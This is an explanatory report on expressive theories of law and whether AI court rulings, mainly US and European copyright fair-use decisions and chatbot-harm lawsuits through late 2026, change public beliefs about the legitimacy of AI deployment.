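# How court rulings on AI affect public beliefs about the legitimacy of AI deployment

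## Legality, legitimacy and the idea that law sends a message

Courts in the United States and several other countries have begun to decide disputes about artificial intelligence. Authors, artists, publishers and record companies have sued AI developers for copying their work to train models, which means adjusting a program on huge collections of text, images or sound until it can produce similar material. Other people have sued because they believe an AI product injured them or a family member. Judges in these cases answer questions of law, which differ from the public's questions about whether the companies are behaving rightly and whether governments should restrict them.

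Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for a change in beliefs or behaviour caused by what legislators or judges declare, rather than by any penalty. If such effects are strong, a decision that training on copyrighted books is lawful could make the AI industry seem more legitimate and weaken demands for safety rules. It could also do the opposite by persuading people that existing law does not protect them. Few researchers have tested either possibility for AI. Most of the evidence comes from older disputes, such as those over same-sex marriage, abortion, smoking and seatbelts, and applies to AI only by analogy.

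### Five things that come apart

An illustrator might learn that a judge has allowed a company to train an image generator on her drawings. She now believes the training is lawful, but still thinks it is wrong. She suspects that most people disagree with her and like the pictures. She accepts that the court had the authority to decide the dispute, and she keeps paying for the fonts and photographs she uses in her work, as copyright law requires. These beliefs and actions are consistent, but a survey that measured only whether she "accepts" the ruling would miss most of them.

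Legality concerns whether the law forbids, permits or requires an act. Perceived moral legitimacy is a person's belief that a practice is rightful, whatever its legal status. This is close to a personal attitude, which is a person's own approval or disapproval. A perceived norm is a belief about what most other people do or approve of. Such a belief can be badly wrong, and it can change even when the person's own attitude does not.

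The word "legitimacy" can be confusing because scholars use it in several ways. Fallon (2005), in *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, sorted its uses in constitutional debate into legal, sociological and moral. Sociological legitimacy depends on people's attitudes, and moral legitimacy on what is actually right. An observer can therefore call a legal system sociologically legitimate without endorsing it, as *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), a commentary on Fallon's later work, states explicitly. Similarly, a poll in which most people called AI training rightful would show what those people believed, but not whether they were correct.

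Most of this writing concerns institutions more than the practices they permit. *Considering Legitimacy* (Metzger, 2020) looked at public acceptance of the US Supreme Court's authority. Political scientists use the term "diffuse support" for lasting trust in an institution that survives an unwelcome decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the philosopher John Rawls held that an institution may be legitimate but unjust, which is roughly the illustrator's view of the court. The sociologist Max Weber counted trust in legality among the three main sources of belief in an authority, along with tradition and faith in a leader. His account does not settle whether that trust extends from the court to the company that won there.

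Obedience is a poor guide to any of these beliefs, since people obey for many reasons. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (2017), notes that most people wouldn't take a frail old person's wallet even if no one were looking, while many need the threat of a sanction to stop them taking sweets from a supermarket bin. In copyright, social norms favour copying so strongly that strict enforcement may reveal how many people are breaking the rule, and so encourage others to break it. Anger at a court can also affect unrelated conduct. Nadler describes a study in which people who thought the outcome of an abortion trial highly unjust were more likely to steal a pen afterwards. But a copyright ruling about AI gives most of the public nothing to obey, so research on why people comply with law is useful here only where it concerns what people believe.

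### What a court decides

In the US federal system, a case normally starts in a district court, where a single judge manages the evidence and any trial. The losing side can appeal to a regional court of appeals, and a few cases go on to the Supreme Court. The holding is the part of a decision that resolves the legal question on the facts of the case. Judges often add remarks that go beyond the holding, but these are not binding. A district judge's holding binds the parties, but other district judges can disagree with it. A court of appeals' holding binds every district court in its region. Two district judges can therefore rule opposite ways on similar AI training, and both rulings stand until a higher court resolves the conflict.

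Many lawsuits end before trial. A judge grants summary judgment when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters and one side must win as a matter of law. The result depends heavily on the evidence the lawyers submit. If authors sue a company but offer no solid evidence that its model has hurt their sales, the company may win, and we then learn little from the win about the next company. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim at an earlier stage decides only that the plaintiff's story, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, although a hurried reader could easily mistake this for a finding against the company. In a settlement, the parties end the dispute by agreement, usually for money and without an admission of fault, as Anthropic and a class of book authors did in 2025. No court then gives a final answer to the questions still in dispute.

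Elected legislators write statutes as general rules in advance, whereas a judge resolves a dispute between named parties about something that has already happened and has to justify the result from existing law. Federal judges hold office for life, so their rulings are weaker evidence of what voters want than legislative votes are. Legislators can also amend a statute if they dislike a court's reading of it. These differences affect how well the evidence on expressive law applies to court rulings, because the standard examples, such as smoking bans, are mostly legislation.

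A court may also merely permit a practice, ruling that it is lawful without requiring or praising it. A judge can rule this way while thinking the practice regrettable.

### Fair use

Permission in the American copyright cases mostly turns on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Quotation in a book review is the familiar example. The Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together, case by case:

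- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work or merely replaces it;
- the nature of the original, since novels and songs get stronger protection than factual writing;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value.

People asked whether AI training is fair would probably consider whether the artist agreed, whether the company credited her, and whether the product is good for the world. None of these is among the four fair use factors, and the artist's income matters only through the market for her work. Someone can therefore accept a finding of fair use and still think the developer behaved badly. The everyday sense of "fair" makes this easy to miss, but researchers would have to test whether people hear the legal term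 as moral approval.

### How scholars came to treat law as expressive

The best-known image for the suspicion that legality carries some moral weight of its own is the halo, from the philosopher Donald Regan's essay *Law's Halo* (1986). Regan denied that people have a general moral obligation to obey the law. He argued that a driver has no reason to stop at a red light in an empty desert, with no one to see and no bad habit to form. In traffic, the driver does have a reason to stop, because other drivers expect people to obey the light. Yet Regan also admitted to a "strong inclination to invest law with a sort of moral halo", and wanted to find out how much of that inclination good reasons could justify.

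Regan was looking for a justification and did not measure anything. Researchers have since borrowed his phrase "law's halo" for a psychological tendency to give moral weight to legal status. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019) looked for this tendency in people's judgements of a driverless car.

In the 1990s several American legal scholars made bolder claims about the meaning of law. Matthew Adler, who became their chief critic, sets out these claims in *Expressive theories of law* (2000). Richard Pildes argued that a bizarrely shaped voting district does harm if it gives the impression that race has overridden every other consideration, even when nobody's vote has lost any weight. Dan Kahan argued that prison plainly condemns an offender, while a fine may suggest that the act was allowed but "you must pay for the privilege". Kahan was writing about crime, but a large AI settlement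 could also be seen as either a rebuke or a licence fee.

Cass Sunstein at first thought that a society might insist on an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons, even without knowing whether the law helped anyone. By 1996, in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, he had moved away from that view. He did not think it a good objection to tradable pollution permits that they treat nature as an ordinary good with a price, if the permits saved billions of dollars for the same environmental protection. He still held that the meaning of law can shift social norms, and that officials should therefore watch what they express. The causal claim about norms is the one that matters for AI rulings, because evidence can count for or against it.

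*Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), by Anderson and Pildes, is the fullest philosophical statement. Anderson and Pildes define expressing a state of mind as manifesting it in speech or action. The person acting need not have that state of mind. Musicians can play sad music without feeling sad, and legislators who merely want to please white voters can pass a law that expresses contempt for black citizens. The person also need not intend anyone to notice, as a shoplifter's furtive glances show. They also argue that what an action expresses partly determines whether it is right or wrong. For example, staying away from your mother in hospital to avoid infecting her is fine, but staying away to spare yourself some unpleasantness is arguably wrong, even though the outward behavior is the same. It would follow that a court could express disregard for artists even if the judge felt none and no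 artist ever read the opinion.

Richard McAdams shifted the focus from morality to behaviour. His lecture on *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, described two ways law works apart from punishment and legitimacy. Law helps people coordinate, and it gives them information about risks or about what others approve of. A driver obeys a one-way sign, for example, because she expects other drivers to obey it and does not want a head-on collision. McAdams had already extended the theory to courts in *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* (2005), arguing that a judge who clears up an ambiguity can influence the disputants, and people who might later have the same dispute, without any threat.

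Coordination doesn't explain much about opinions of AI, because a newspaper reader forming an opinion of a chatbot company isn't trying to coordinate with other readers. If McAdams's theory applies to her at all, it applies through the information a law or ruling conveys.

### Adler's objection

Adler argued against the idea that the meaning of a law has moral weight in itself. Adler observed that a utilitarian would agree that officials ought to announce whatever leaves people best off. But then the announcement matters for its effects, and the same words may have different effects in different places.

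Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, tests this position with an invented king, Rex III, who stamps the identity papers of black and Jewish subjects in large red letters and fines them for walking in the parks. Everyone else in the kingdom thinks Rex is an idiot, a private fund repays the fines, and nobody's standing or self-respect suffers. On Adler's view, as Koppelman reads it, Rex's targets have no grounds for complaint. Koppelman thinks they do, because people need recognition and an insult wrongs them even when it does no further damage. For example, Justice Thurgood Marshall loved to tell how some tourists at the Supreme Court mistook him for the lift operator. The tourists insulted him even though he seems to have enjoyed the episode.

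Anderson and Pildes answered that Adler had confused expression with communication. In a reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler said that the two sides had been arguing about different things. An "expressive theory of law" may concern a decision's linguistic meaning, what it indicates (as dark clouds indicate rain), the attitudes it manifests, or its cultural impact. Adler had criticised only theories of linguistic meaning.

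Adler's argument makes the empirical question more pressing, because if a law's meaning matters only through its effects, we need to know what those effects are. Adler granted that official statements can have a cultural impact, but added, in a passage Koppelman quotes, that this depends on such things as whether voters are "even listening". Whichever side one takes about King Rex, one still has to find out whether anyone thinks better of an AI company after it wins in court.

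### From a ruling to a demand for regulation

For a ruling to change the politics of AI, several things have to happen in turn:

1. A court decides a case about AI.
2. People hear of the decision.
3. They revise a belief, either about what others approve of or about right and wrong.
4. They come to judge the deployment of AI differently.
5. They demand more regulation, or less.

This is a hypothesis, based mainly on research about voting, punishment, traffic and smoking. Only Huang studied judgements of AI. The hypothesis can fail at any step, including the first, because the parties may settle before a judge rules.

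People are less likely to hear of a court decision than lawyers tend to suppose. Nadler cites research in which people knew the relevant law poorly, even when they had reason to know it, and assumed that the law was whatever they thought it should be. The second finding complicates research on public opinion about AI, because people who approve of AI training may guess that it is legal for that reason. A survey would then show a correlation between approval and belief in legality, even though no ruling had changed anyone's mind.

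People who do hear about a ruling may not change their minds. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in 2015 that there is no evidence that people willingly give up their own moral judgement for a legal one they consider mistaken. Nadler concedes that this is probably true, but replies that such conflicts are fairly uncommon, and that people often have no firm opinion and only want to do things properly. If the same holds for AI, a ruling should have little effect on the views of illustrators and more on those of people who have never thought about training data. Nadler also argues that people understand law through the groups they belong to. The same decision could therefore move members of a programmers' forum and a writers' union in opposite directions.

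Public opinion may also shape the law. In *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's book, Gulati suggests that legislators may have acted against smoking only after voters knew the danger, and points out that many people ignore the government on vaccines and climate change. Judges answer less directly to voters than legislators do, so public opinion may influence their rulings less. But AI products improve and spread while lawsuits continue, and opinion could shift for that reason alone.

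Even if a ruling persuades someone that training on novels is acceptable, she has learned nothing about whether a hospital should let a model read its scans or whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager. She would have to generalise from copying to deployment, and nothing in the court's reasoning requires her to.

A person who considers AI deployment legitimate may still want legislators to regulate it, just as many people consider driving and medicine legitimate and want strict rules for both. Someone who dislikes AI may see a developer win in court and conclude that only a new statute will stop it.

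## What courts have decided about AI

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed eight new lawsuits over AI that month, adding to dozens already under way. The three leading US rulings on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use reach different conclusions. Judges have ruled less often on harm to people who use AI products, and usually at an early stage of the case. These rulings are direct evidence of what the law lets AI companies do, but not of what the public believes.

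### Two rulings in San Francisco

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal district court ruled within two days of each other on whether AI developers could train models on books. Both sided with the developer on this question, but for very different reasons.

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on selections from them.

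Judge William Alsup treated the training and the library as separate uses of the books. He held that training was fair use because it was "transformative", the legal term for a use that serves a new purpose. He compared the model to a reader who later writes something new, and called it "unthinkable" to charge such a reader each time she drew on an old book. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. But keeping the pirated library was not fair use, and Anthropic faced a trial over it.

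The authors complained only about what went into the model. They did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, so Alsup did not have to decide whether a chatbot infringes copyright when it reproduces a passage from a novel.

The trial never took place because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. US law normally lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books covered by the settlement, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book and reports that authors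 or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, and calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

The settlement stemmed from Anthropic's legal exposure over piracy. Alsup had already ruled for the company on training on books without permission, so the $3,000 is a poor guide to what a licence to train would cost. The settlement also ended the case before a court of appeals could review Alsup's reasoning, so his view of training remains that of one district judge.

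The second case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, concerned thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. He thought authors could often win by arguing "market dilution". A model trained on romance novels can help people produce large numbers of new ones. Even if none of the new books copies a sentence, readers may buy fewer of the originals, which may give people less reason to write.

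The thirteen authors had barely made this argument and had little evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that he had found only that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. He expected that developers would generally have to pay copyright holders, but this was not part of his holding. Because the case was not a class action, other authors can still sue Meta with better evidence.

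The two judges disagreed openly about dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless books with very little time or effort. A later court that sides with Chhabria will need evidence about sales, and the answer could differ between cheap genre fiction and the work of a famous novelist. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each judge ruled on the evidence before him and left later courts to decide the question on the facts of their own cases.

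### A loss for a legal search tool

On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against an AI developer in a copyright case about AI training. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether such training can be fair use.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service for finding and reading court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS trained it:

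1. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court decisions in response.
2. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.
3. They labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. ROSS converted the memos into a format that its program could read, and the program learned which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.

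ROSS's finished product showed users only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns, and no headnotes. ROSS still lost because Montgomery-Reeves and two colleagues held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had run advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms had switched to it.

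The court upheld a ruling by Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, on 2,243 headnotes. The ABA Journal reported that Bibas had changed his mind during the case before ruling partly for Thomson Reuters in February 2025. He also counted harm to a second market, the sale of data for training AI. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes his view that an effect on a "potential market" of this kind was enough. If courts applied that reasoning to chatbots, it would help any publisher that could sell its archive to a developer.

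The decision's reach is disputed. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that ROSS's program was not generative AI, because it created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had urged the court to rule narrowly. Its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, accepted that copying by an AI company might be fair use in other circumstances. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

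Advocates on both sides also treated the ruling as important. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a copyright owners' group, treats the ruling as a bad sign for companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

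*ROSS* applies to generative AI only by analogy. The analogy seems closer for a chatbot that competes with a newspaper by summarising its stories than for one that helps a programmer find a bug. The decision also does not bind judges in California or New York, where the largest cases are.

### The OpenAI litigation and the Justice Department

The largest undecided case is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar suits to Judge Sidney Stein. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works.

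In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 1 September the US Department of Justice had filed a statement supporting OpenAI's position on training. The department is not a party, but a federal statute allows it to tell any US court about the government's interest in a case. Stein does not have to agree with the department.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) divides the making of a chatbot into three stages: acquiring texts, training the model on them, and producing outputs for users. The department argued that each stage is a separate use needing its own analysis, and it addressed only training. It did not defend downloading from pirate sites, and it accepted that an output reconstructing a protected work might not be transformative.

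The department argued that OpenAI copies articles in training to build an interactive model, whereas a newspaper publishes them to inform or entertain readers. It said that the only market harm that counts comes from a substitute for the author's own expression, and that training cannot provide one because it shows nothing to the public. A chatbot's new article might draw readers away from a newspaper, but in the department's view that harm does not count, because nobody owns a genre.

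The department therefore attacked Chhabria's dilution theory as "deeply flawed". It noted that the novelist Joan Didion had typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and argued that Chhabria's logic would have made her liable to Hemingway whenever she published. The comparison leaves out scale, the fact Chhabria relied on most. Didion could not write thousands of books a day or sell that ability to millions of customers.

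The department also made policy arguments. It warned that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, and most of the money would go to established media companies. It added that foreign developers who ignore American copyright would gain an advantage, and that AI matters for national security. It took no position on whether a licensing system would be practical.

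Others gave Stein definite answers. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible and that market dilution is a poor fit for a law of individual rights. But he accepts that less direct substitution might count as harm in some circumstances. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that strong licensing markets for training already exist, that training is not transformative, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer. It also argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on either of the San Francisco rulings.

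The Justice Department's position has already come up in one other court. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to the department's statement before the court ruled. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support ROSS, and ROSS lost. Because the department was writing about large language models and ROSS built a search engine, the loss is weak evidence of how Stein will respond.

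On 6 November 2026, Stein allowed 56 briefs from outsiders, including film-makers, librarians, economists and technology firms. On 11 November, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein would soon take up the question. Stein had probably still not ruled by the start of December. Harfield's summary of the month's copyright news, published on 1 December, leads with the new lawsuits and a dispute in Australia, and a decision from Stein would surely have come first.

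### When the model repeats its training data

In another pending case, three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, have asked a California federal judge to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers want her to find infringement both in the training and in what Claude wrote for users.

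The judge's remarks in court suggest that the outcome is uncertain. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute. On 4 November, a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend that complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

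European judges have ruled on related questions. They ask whether a specific exception in the statute covers the copying, rather than applying the American doctrine of fair use.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the rest of the copyright claim, which argued that the model was itself an illegal copy brought into the country, because she found that it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty later got permission to appeal on this point. The judge also found that some outputs infringed Getty's trade marks, because early versions of the model had produced pictures with imitations of its watermarks. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts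 With Rulings and Settlements*, emphasises that the judge held Stability AI responsible for those outputs, not the users who had typed the requests. The judgment leaves open whether training an image generator in Britain without permission would be lawful.

A week later, a regional court in Munich took a different view of what a model contains. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could repeat in response to simple requests. The court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that the copyright exception for automated analysis of text and data does not cover such copies. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. OpenAI could appeal, so the judgment was not final.

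The two courts examined different models and different evidence. Proving that a chatbot has memorised a famous chorus is much easier than finding one photograph among the billions used to train an image generator. The difference between their rulings still matters greatly, because distributing a model that contains copies may infringe copyright in any country, even if the developer trained it elsewhere.

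A third European case favoured developers. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that assembles lists of images for training, because it had downloaded one of his pictures. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that an exception for scientific research covered the download, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. Neither ruling decided whether a company may train a commercial model on the same pictures.

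### Harm to the people who use AI

The best-known case on chatbot harm concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, partly on the ground that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product because of its design, but not because of the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families,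 before any jury had decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused her son's death.

After Conway's order, companies in other chatbot cases can no longer assume that a judge will end the case at the outset by ruling that the output is speech. But other judges may reject her preliminary view.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, argued that Workday's recruitment software screened people out by race, age and disability. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer had turned him down. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue, on the theory that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands over the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for a nationwide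 group action by applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so the group could be huge. Neither order found that the software discriminates.

Other courts have issued final rulings, mostly on smaller questions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the false answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

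The closest thing to a verdict on the safety of a deployed AI system came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software. The jury found against Tesla on claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, and held it liable for about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The finding applies to chatbots only by analogy, but the jurors heard evidence about how the product behaved and what the company had told drivers, which the courts in the copyright cases did not need to consider.

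### What kind of question each court answered

The table sorts these cases by the question in dispute. *Bartz* appears twice because Alsup answered two questions differently.

| Question | Case | Answer | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Fair use | No appeal court reviewed it |
| | *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, June 2025) | Fair use on a weak record | Market dilution, with better evidence |
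| | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Third Circuit, September 2026) | Not fair use for a direct competitor | Generative AI |
| | *Kneschke v. LAION* (Hamburg, 2024 and 2025) | Lawful under a research exception | Training of commercial models |
| | OpenAI litigation (New York) | No ruling found by early December 2026 | Fair use as a whole |
| Source of data | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Pirated library not fair use; $1.5 billion settlement, final approval July 2026 | Piracy by other developers |
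| Output | *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | Memorised lyrics infringe | Appeal |
| | *Getty v. Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | Model not a copy; some trade mark infringement | Training in Britain; appeal |
| | Music publishers v. Anthropic (California) | Undecided after October 2026 hearings | Training and outputs |
| | *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia, May 2025) | No defamation | Cases where a reader believes the output |
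| Harm to users | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida, May 2025) | Most claims could proceed; settled January 2026 | Whether the app was defective |
| | *Mobley v. Workday* (California, 2024 and 2025) | Claims and group action could proceed | Whether the software discriminates |
| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia, 2024) | Airline liable for wrong advice | Little; a small claim |
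| | Tesla Autopilot verdict (Florida, August 2025) | Tesla partly liable | Appeal |

Only four of the thirteen disputes concern harm to people using or subject to a deployed product. In two of them, *Garcia* and *Mobley*, the judges decided who could sue and on what legal theory, but not whether the product was at fault. The Air Canada case was about a wrong answer on fares. The Tesla case is the only one of the four in which a court heard the evidence and decided whether an automated system was dangerously designed.

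### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Fair use is a defence against copyright claims. A developer that wins on fair use does not have to pay the copyright owners for that copying, but the ruling does not protect it from a parent who says that a chatbot harmed her child, or from a job applicant who alleges discrimination. Anthropic could cite *Bartz* against another novelist, for example, but not to defend itself against an injured user. A developer can also lose on fair use when nobody has suggested that its product is dangerous, as ROSS did with its search engine.

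In the United States, a company can generally release a chatbot unless a statute or regulator prevents it. The company does not need a court's approval, and a judge becomes involved only when somebody sues. If the judge dismisses a claim for damages, that does not mean the judge has inspected the chatbot and found it safe.

Two district judges in California have accepted a fair use defence to training on books, one of them because the authors had offered too little evidence. Both found the training highly transformative, and an author who objects to training as such lost that argument in *Bartz*. But one of the judges expected most developers to have to pay, an appeals court has since rejected the defence for a different kind of system, and a Munich court ruled against OpenAI. The claim that courts have "approved" AI therefore has some support on training, but almost none on deployment, where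 most rulings on harm to users have allowed claims to go ahead. Those rulings don't show that courts have condemned AI either.

Rulings on training can still affect which products reach the public. A judge who finds infringement may order a company to destroy the copies it made, and the copyright owners might ask for the model to be destroyed too. Licence fees could also make a model too expensive for a small developer to build. The Justice Department argued in its statement that a few infringing outputs would not justify an order blocking a model's outputs generally. If Stein disagreed, OpenAI might have to withdraw or retrain a product that nobody had shown to be unsafe. If he ruled for OpenAI on training, users could still sue the company over harm from its product.

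## How news of a ruling reaches the public

A court ruling can directly change the beliefs only of people who hear of it, and Americans hear little about their courts. *Dim public awareness of Supreme Court as major rulings loom* (Dost, 2015) reported that many Americans did not know even the facts of some of the Supreme Court's most important decisions. *Public Reaction to Supreme Court Decisions* (Hoekstra, 2003) says that at most one or two decisions a year cause much national controversy. It also cites a 1989 *Washington Post* survey in which 9% of people could name William Rehnquist as Chief Justice, while 54% could name Joseph Wapner, the judge on the television show *The People's Court*.

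This research is about the US Supreme Court, so it applies to AI rulings only by analogy. The lower courts that have ruled on AI usually get less coverage, although a $1.5 billion settlement attracts coverage whichever court handles the case.

### Who hears

National averages can mislead, because pollsters may ask too late or in the wrong place. In work from 1993 (with a colleague) and 1995, the political scientists Franklin and Kosaki interviewed people in St. Louis and across the country shortly after Supreme Court decisions and found high levels of attention. According to Hoekstra's summary of the 1995 study, media coverage was critical to whether people knew about a case, but they also learned more if they were better educated, followed politics or cared about the issue. *Vouching for the Court* (2015) similarly found that news consumption, income, knowledge of the Court and warm feelings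 towards it all predicted awareness of a ruling that upheld state-funded vouchers for religious schools.

Hoekstra interviewed residents of the communities where four fairly ordinary cases had begun, before and after each ruling. One community was Sweet Home, Oregon, a logging town with a lot to lose in a dispute over the northern spotted owl. Another case concerned Oklahoma's attempt to tax petrol from two filling stations that belonged to a Native American tribe. Hoekstra reports that a substantial number of residents had heard of the decision, especially in the immediate community. The rulings had no significant effect on what residents thought about the issues, but they did affect what residents thought of the Court.

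The people who hear the most about an AI copyright case are probably those in the occupations it affects, rather than those in a particular town. Hoekstra cites a 1978 study by Berkson, who found that occupational groups knew a lot about cases that affected their jobs. Novelists, publishers and programmers have probably heard more about *Bartz* than nurses or bus drivers have. But they are more likely to have held a firm opinion before the ruling, and Hoekstra expected such people to be harder to persuade because they have both the motive and the knowledge to argue back.

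Pollsters appear not to have asked the public whether they have heard of AI lawsuits, so nobody knows what share of Americans have heard of *Bartz* or *ROSS*. The available surveys measure awareness of AI in general or of the companies involved in it. In June and July 2026, 76% of the 1,320 US adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but only 23% had heard a great deal. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 47% had heard little or nothing. Caltech researchers (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which of ten technology and AI companies they had heard of, but recognising a company does not imply knowing about the lawsuits.

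People who hear about a ruling probably hear about it from journalists or each other more often than from a chatbot. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that in Gallup's May polling, 7% of US adults relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, and 57% did not use them for news at all.

### What changes in the retelling

Few people read judges' opinions, so most rely on summaries. Linos and Twist (2016) argue in *The Supreme Court, the Media, and Public Opinion* that earlier research overlooked the media's critical role in communicating the Court's decisions. AI rulings are easy to misreport because their meaning depends heavily on their conditions.

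In 2026 the blog beSpacific reposted a summary saying that Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey* had reached "the opposite conclusion" to Judge Alsup in *Bartz*. Both judges found the training to be fair use, though they disagreed about market harm. A reader of the repost would naturally think that Meta had lost.

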